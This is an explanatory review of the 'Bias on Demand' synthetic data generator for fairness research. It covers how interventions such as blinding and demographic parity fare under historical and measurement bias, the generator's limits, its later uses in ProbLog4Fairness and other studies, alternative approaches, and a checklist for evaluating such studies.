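Baumann and colleagues report that demographic parity reduced accuracy more than other criteria did in many of their experiments, and that the loss from mitigation generally grew with the bias. The exceptions depend on whether the groups' true labels differ. If they do, equal approval rates reduce accuracy because some decisions have to go against the true label. If only the records differ, equal rates can improve accuracy, as in the last row of the 2022 table, where it rises from 83.3% to 84.3%. Measured against the recorded label, the same intervention would appear to reduce accuracy.

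The loss of accuracy from a fairness intervention can be hard to see when the disadvantaged group is small. With historical bias on R and Y, equalising approval rates lowered overall accuracy by 3.8 points when the groups were at full size. After random undersampling of A=1, the loss was only 0.9 points because the intervention changed fewer decisions, but the difference in accuracy between the groups still grew from 4.2 to 6.5 points. Castelnovo and colleagues therefore recommend looking at that difference as well as overall accuracy.

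Demographic parity, a form of post-processing, worked against measurement bias on the target when that bias was uniform. Baumann's thesis leaves this out when it summarizes the 2023 findings as showing that post-processing is effective except against measurement bias on the target. The table below separates demographic parity from the criteria that use the label. Its entries for blinding under label bias hold only if the remaining features are unrelated to the group.

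| Bias | Blinding | Demographic parity | Criteria that use the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, on R | No effect | Equal approval rates, lower accuracy | Each meets its own target; other gaps can widen |
| Historical, on Y | Equal approval rates, lower accuracy | Equal approval rates, lower accuracy | Each meets its own target; other gaps can widen |
| Measurement, on R | Creates gaps on every criterion | Little to correct if the model sees A | Little to correct if the model sees A |
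| Measurement, on Y, uniform | Closes every gap | Closes every gap | Fail on the true label |
| Measurement, on Y, varying with salary | Closes every gap | Equalises approval rates only | Fail on the true label |
| Random undersampling or omission of R, alone | No gap to close | No gap to close | No gap to close |

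## Judging whether the results carry over to real data

Suppose a new intervention closes every gap on a generated dataset with measurement bias on the label. This would show that the intervention can correct the bias when the bias takes the form written in the equations. The intervention would help a particular bank only if the bank's records have this kind of bias, in a form close enough to the generated one, and the experiment provides no evidence of either.

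A failure can be more conclusive than a success, because one generated dataset is enough to refute a general claim. In the admissions example, withholding group membership (blinding) created gaps on all five criteria, so it is not always harmless. Baumann and colleagues note that this result agrees with earlier work by Lipton and colleagues. Demographic parity fully succeeded against biased labels, but that success depended on a uniform shift, so it does not support a general claim.

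Researchers can also make an intervention more likely to succeed by choosing which bias to simulate. *FairSelect* (2026), a study of fairness methods for clinical prediction, uses synthetic datasets that each contain the bias a particular intervention is meant to correct. Success on such a dataset confirms that the intervention works as intended, but not that clinics' data have that bias.

### The limits of the model and the authors' replies

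Baumann and colleagues describe their equations as one possible formalisation, chosen to be simple while covering the main types of bias, and they invite variations. Such variations could answer several objections, but users still have to build and test them.

The relationships between variables are mostly linear, and the biases on salary and on the label are uniform shifts. The authors chose these forms for simplicity and accept that others may be more realistic. Their supplement tests one non-linear bias on the label, so it is still unclear how the other results would change under non-linear forms. It would help to test any new intervention on both linear and non-linear forms.

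Shifting a group's average also leaves out biases that affect the spread or reliability of its data. "Bias on Demand" acknowledges that historical bias can affect the spread. As an example of lower reliability, a bank that has lent to fewer women may have noisier records on them, even if those records are no less favourable on average. If fewer than half of applicants repay, this noise alone can lower women's approval rate, because fewer women stand out as safe borrowers. The published equations cannot produce this case because they give both groups' proxies the same noise.

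The generator has a single binary group variable, so it cannot represent a disadvantage specific to, say, older women. A bank could approve men and women at equal rates while refusing most older women, if it approved enough younger women. Users could vary the model here too, as the paper invites them to, but the change would be larger because every bias would need a strength for each combination of groups, and each fairness criterion would have to compare more than two rates.

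The authors gave the model only two features besides group membership so that unnecessary complexity would not hide the patterns they wanted to show. This makes results easy to trace to an equation, but it can make blinding look more effective than it would be on real data. Blinding removed label bias only because salary and neighbourhood were unrelated to gender. A real loan file may also list occupation, working hours and past employers, which together can reveal an applicant's gender.

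The authors also say they make no explicit assumptions about causal paths. A historical bias of 3 on salary could stand for pay discrimination, unequal schooling or years spent caring for children, and the generated data would be the same. The data therefore cannot be used to test a method that corrects for only some of these causes. A user can regenerate a woman's record as a man's by setting A=0 and keeping the same random draws, but this shows only what the equations would give a man, not how gender affects pay in reality.

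Finally, the framework cannot identify which bias a real dataset has. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that people generally do not know this and must rely on prior assumptions to interpret their data. A bank deciding whether to equalise approval rates therefore needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as an audit of how clerks recorded equally late payments by men and women.

### ProbLog4Fairness and a test with real annotators

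Adriaensen and colleagues made the fullest later use of the generator in work they presented at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2026. Users of their method, ProbLog4Fairness, must describe how the bias arises by writing a short program in ProbLog, a language for rules that hold with a given probability. For example, a user might write a rule that bias causes 10% of creditworthy applicants from poor neighbourhoods to be rejected.

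During training, a neural network predicts the unbiased label. The program converts this prediction into the label that the biased records would probably show, and the network learns by comparing that label with the recorded one. If only the labels are biased, the user can discard the program after training and use the network's predictions directly.

To test the method, Adriaensen and colleagues rewrote the Bias on Demand equations for binary features, with one resource and three secondary features. In their version, bias randomly changes favourable values to unfavourable ones rather than subtracting from a value. A label bias of 0.3 therefore flips 30% of the positive labels in group A=1, which is easier to interpret than β=3 in the original. They also added an optional difference between the groups' true labels that they do not treat as bias. Their equation for historical bias on the resource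 omits A, so the bias would affect both groups. The omission is probably a misprint, since the matching equation for the secondary features includes A.

They trained on biased data, tested on unbiased labels and compared their method with five others:

- **Lower baseline:** a network trained on the biased data without any correction.
- **Upper baseline:** a network trained on the unbiased data, as a standard for the corrections to approach.
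- **Blinding:** a network trained without the sensitive attribute.
- **Massaging:** a method that changes some labels before training, from negative to positive in the disadvantaged group and from positive to negative in the other.
- **Error parity:** a post-processing method, used here to enforce demographic parity.

When the program had the correct bias strength, ProbLog4Fairness came close to the upper baseline in both accuracy and the gap between groups. This held for label, measurement and historical bias. Blinding, massaging and error parity generally closed the gap but were less accurate.

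When the groups also really differed, these three methods removed the whole difference between them, while ProbLog4Fairness removed only the part caused by bias. But ProbLog4Fairness had an advantage because it was given the strength of the bias.

Adriaensen and colleagues tested what happens when that knowledge is wrong by fixing the label bias at 0.3 and varying the strength the program assumed. Accuracy was highest at the correct value, and small errors did little harm. A user could estimate the strength from people who have both a biased and an unbiased label. The researchers calculated that 184 members of the disadvantaged group whose unbiased label is positive are enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. That margin is wide for a rate of 30%, and by the same formula a margin of 5 points would require about 738 such people.

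The student-exam test used human bias instead of simulated bias. The dataset records 856 students' features, such as study time and alcohol consumption, and whether they passed. Lenders and Calders (2023) asked annotators to predict the results from these features, after priming them in a way that biased their predictions against male students. The dataset therefore has both a biased label and the actual result.

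Adriaensen and colleagues trained on the annotators' predictions and tested on the actual results. ProbLog4Fairness achieved a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than blinding, massaging or error parity. Its gap between groups also approached the gap in the actual results. But ProbLog4Fairness was further from the upper baseline than on synthetic data, probably because the annotators had other biases that the program did not describe.

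A simpler program, which assumed that annotators never wrongly predicted a pass, did better than the full one on both measures. This may be because only 149 students failed, which makes the rate of wrongly predicted passes hard to estimate.

The test was still easier than a real application because Adriaensen and colleagues estimated the bias rates from the actual exam results. A bank with only biased records could not do this. One lesson from the generated data carried over. When they scored the methods on the annotators' labels, the competing corrections appeared to perform better, just as scoring on recorded labels had favoured the worse policy in the simplified lending example.

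A similar pattern appeared in photographs of celebrities, for which other researchers had corrected inconsistent labels for whether a person's mouth was slightly open. Training on the corrected labels improved the F1 score by about 10%, and ProbLog4Fairness achieved part of that improvement when trained on the original labels. It did much better when it corrected for three attributes linked to labelling errors (smiling, blur and high cheekbones) than for only one. Correcting for a single bias can therefore leave others in place.

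### Later studies that use the original equations

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested eight fairness interventions on synthetic data made with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much anyone can learn about a single person. They used Bias on Demand and three datasets about real people. The most consistent intervention was reject option classification, which reverses some decisions near the threshold to reduce the gap between groups. It reduced the gaps in all six Bias on Demand settings, often to nearly zero.

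Angelozzi and Arcolezi increased the bias until the fairness gaps were large, reaching strengths of 10 and 15, whereas the original experiments stopped at 9. If the resource follows the paper's distribution, a historical bias of 10 gives about 85% of group A=1 a negative value. Another of their settings only undersamples this group at random, and undersampling at that level caused no gap in the original experiments. An intervention would have little to correct there unless the privacy noise created a gap.

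Equalised odds post-processing, which equalises true and false positive rates, also reduced the gaps under measurement bias on the label. In the 2023 experiments, criteria of this kind failed when scored on the true label. The two results would be compatible if Angelozzi and Arcolezi scored decisions on the recorded label, but they describe the target only as "the binary value Y", so it is unclear which label they used.

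Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) used the generator in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* to study a bank that learns about repayment only from the loans it grants. They compared five lending strategies across many combinations of bias, scored them on the true label and found that none was best in every case. One strategy, which accounted for what refused applicants might have repaid, did well under label bias but ranked worst on fairness when the salary proxy was biased. If they had tested only one type of bias, they could have recommended this strategy much too broadly.

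Several inconsistencies make Lee and colleagues' results harder to use. They call A=0 the disadvantaged minority, but the biases affect A=1, so readers could mistake which group a gap favours. In the main text, they report that one strategy earns higher profits under measurement bias on the label, but in the appendix they call it consistently the least profitable. They report 10,935 configurations, but the values they list multiply to 32,805.

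### Alternatives and the claim of novelty

The 2023 paper by Baumann and colleagues had precedents. In 2021, Blanzeisky, Cunningham and Kennedy introduced synthetic datasets with an adjustable level of bias. In 2022, Akpinar and colleagues described a sandbox tool that injects chosen biases and compares a model's predictions with the labels from before the injection. Baumann and colleagues cite neither work and wrote that they knew of no structured way to generate data with various types of bias.

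*fAux* (2022) describes another approach, which joins real datasets through deliberately biased sampling. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how strongly the label depends on the protected variable. The approach keeps some of the noise and non-linear relationships of real data, but it varies only historical bias.

The sandbox tool is the closest to a counterexample, and it makes the 2023 statement too broad. The paper's stronger claim to novelty is its compact set of equations, which separates historical bias from measurement bias and connects each to a moral worldview.

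Another option is to simulate the lending process itself. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) gives simulated people jobs, homes, wealth and a network of peers with whom they sometimes exchange money. People need enough trust to join the network, so the privileged group benefits more from it. Disadvantage can therefore build up over time, which the equations of Bias on Demand do not represent.

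The researcher controls two sources of bias, the relative size of the groups and a percentage that raises the privileged group's loan scores and lowers the other group's. Inácio and colleagues tested 16 combinations and flipped 5% of labels to imitate measurement errors. Training with a demographic parity constraint ranked first for fairness in all 16 scenarios when the model received the data in one batch. Even with both settings at neutral, the privileged group starts with more wealth and better chances of having a job, so the tests have no unbiased baseline. The models also predict loan approvals, which the score adjustment has already skewed, so high accuracy can mean that a model reproduces the bias.

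| Approach | What the researcher can set | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bias on Demand | The type and strength of each bias | Two features, one binary group variable and mostly uniform shifts |
| ProbLog4Fairness version | The chance that bias flips a value, and a real difference between groups | Binary features |
| Agent-based loan simulation | Group sizes and an adjustment to loan scores | Groups differ even at neutral settings |
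| Merged real datasets | The strength of historical bias and how the datasets combine | Artificial combinations of records |
| Real data with biased and unbiased labels | Nothing about the bias itself | A second set of trustworthy labels, which is hard to obtain |

It makes sense to first use a generator to find out when an intervention fails, then test the intervention on a real dataset with two sets of labels. The real dataset covers only one history of bias, but the researcher's equations don't determine the form of that bias.

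### A checklist for reading a study

- **Which label did the researchers use for scoring?** If the label is biased, they should report results on the true label and preferably on the recorded one too.
- **Why did they choose this type of bias?** A study that recommends an intervention for a real setting needs evidence that the setting has that bias.
- **How strong is the bias?** Look for the effect on people's values and labels as well as β, and for results at moderate strengths.
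- **Did they include a control without bias?** Without one, it is hard to tell what the added bias caused.
- **What did the intervention know?** It may have received the correct bias strength, or group membership that a real user could not obtain.
- **Does the result survive a change in the equations?** Useful variations include a non-uniform bias, unequal noise and additional features related to the group.
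- **How much do results vary between generated datasets?** A small difference from a single run may be chance.
- **Can someone else reproduce the data?** The study should report every setting, the random seeds and the version of the code, and state which group the bias disadvantages.
- **Did they test on real data with a second set of labels?** If so, check whether they also used the unbiased labels to tune the intervention.
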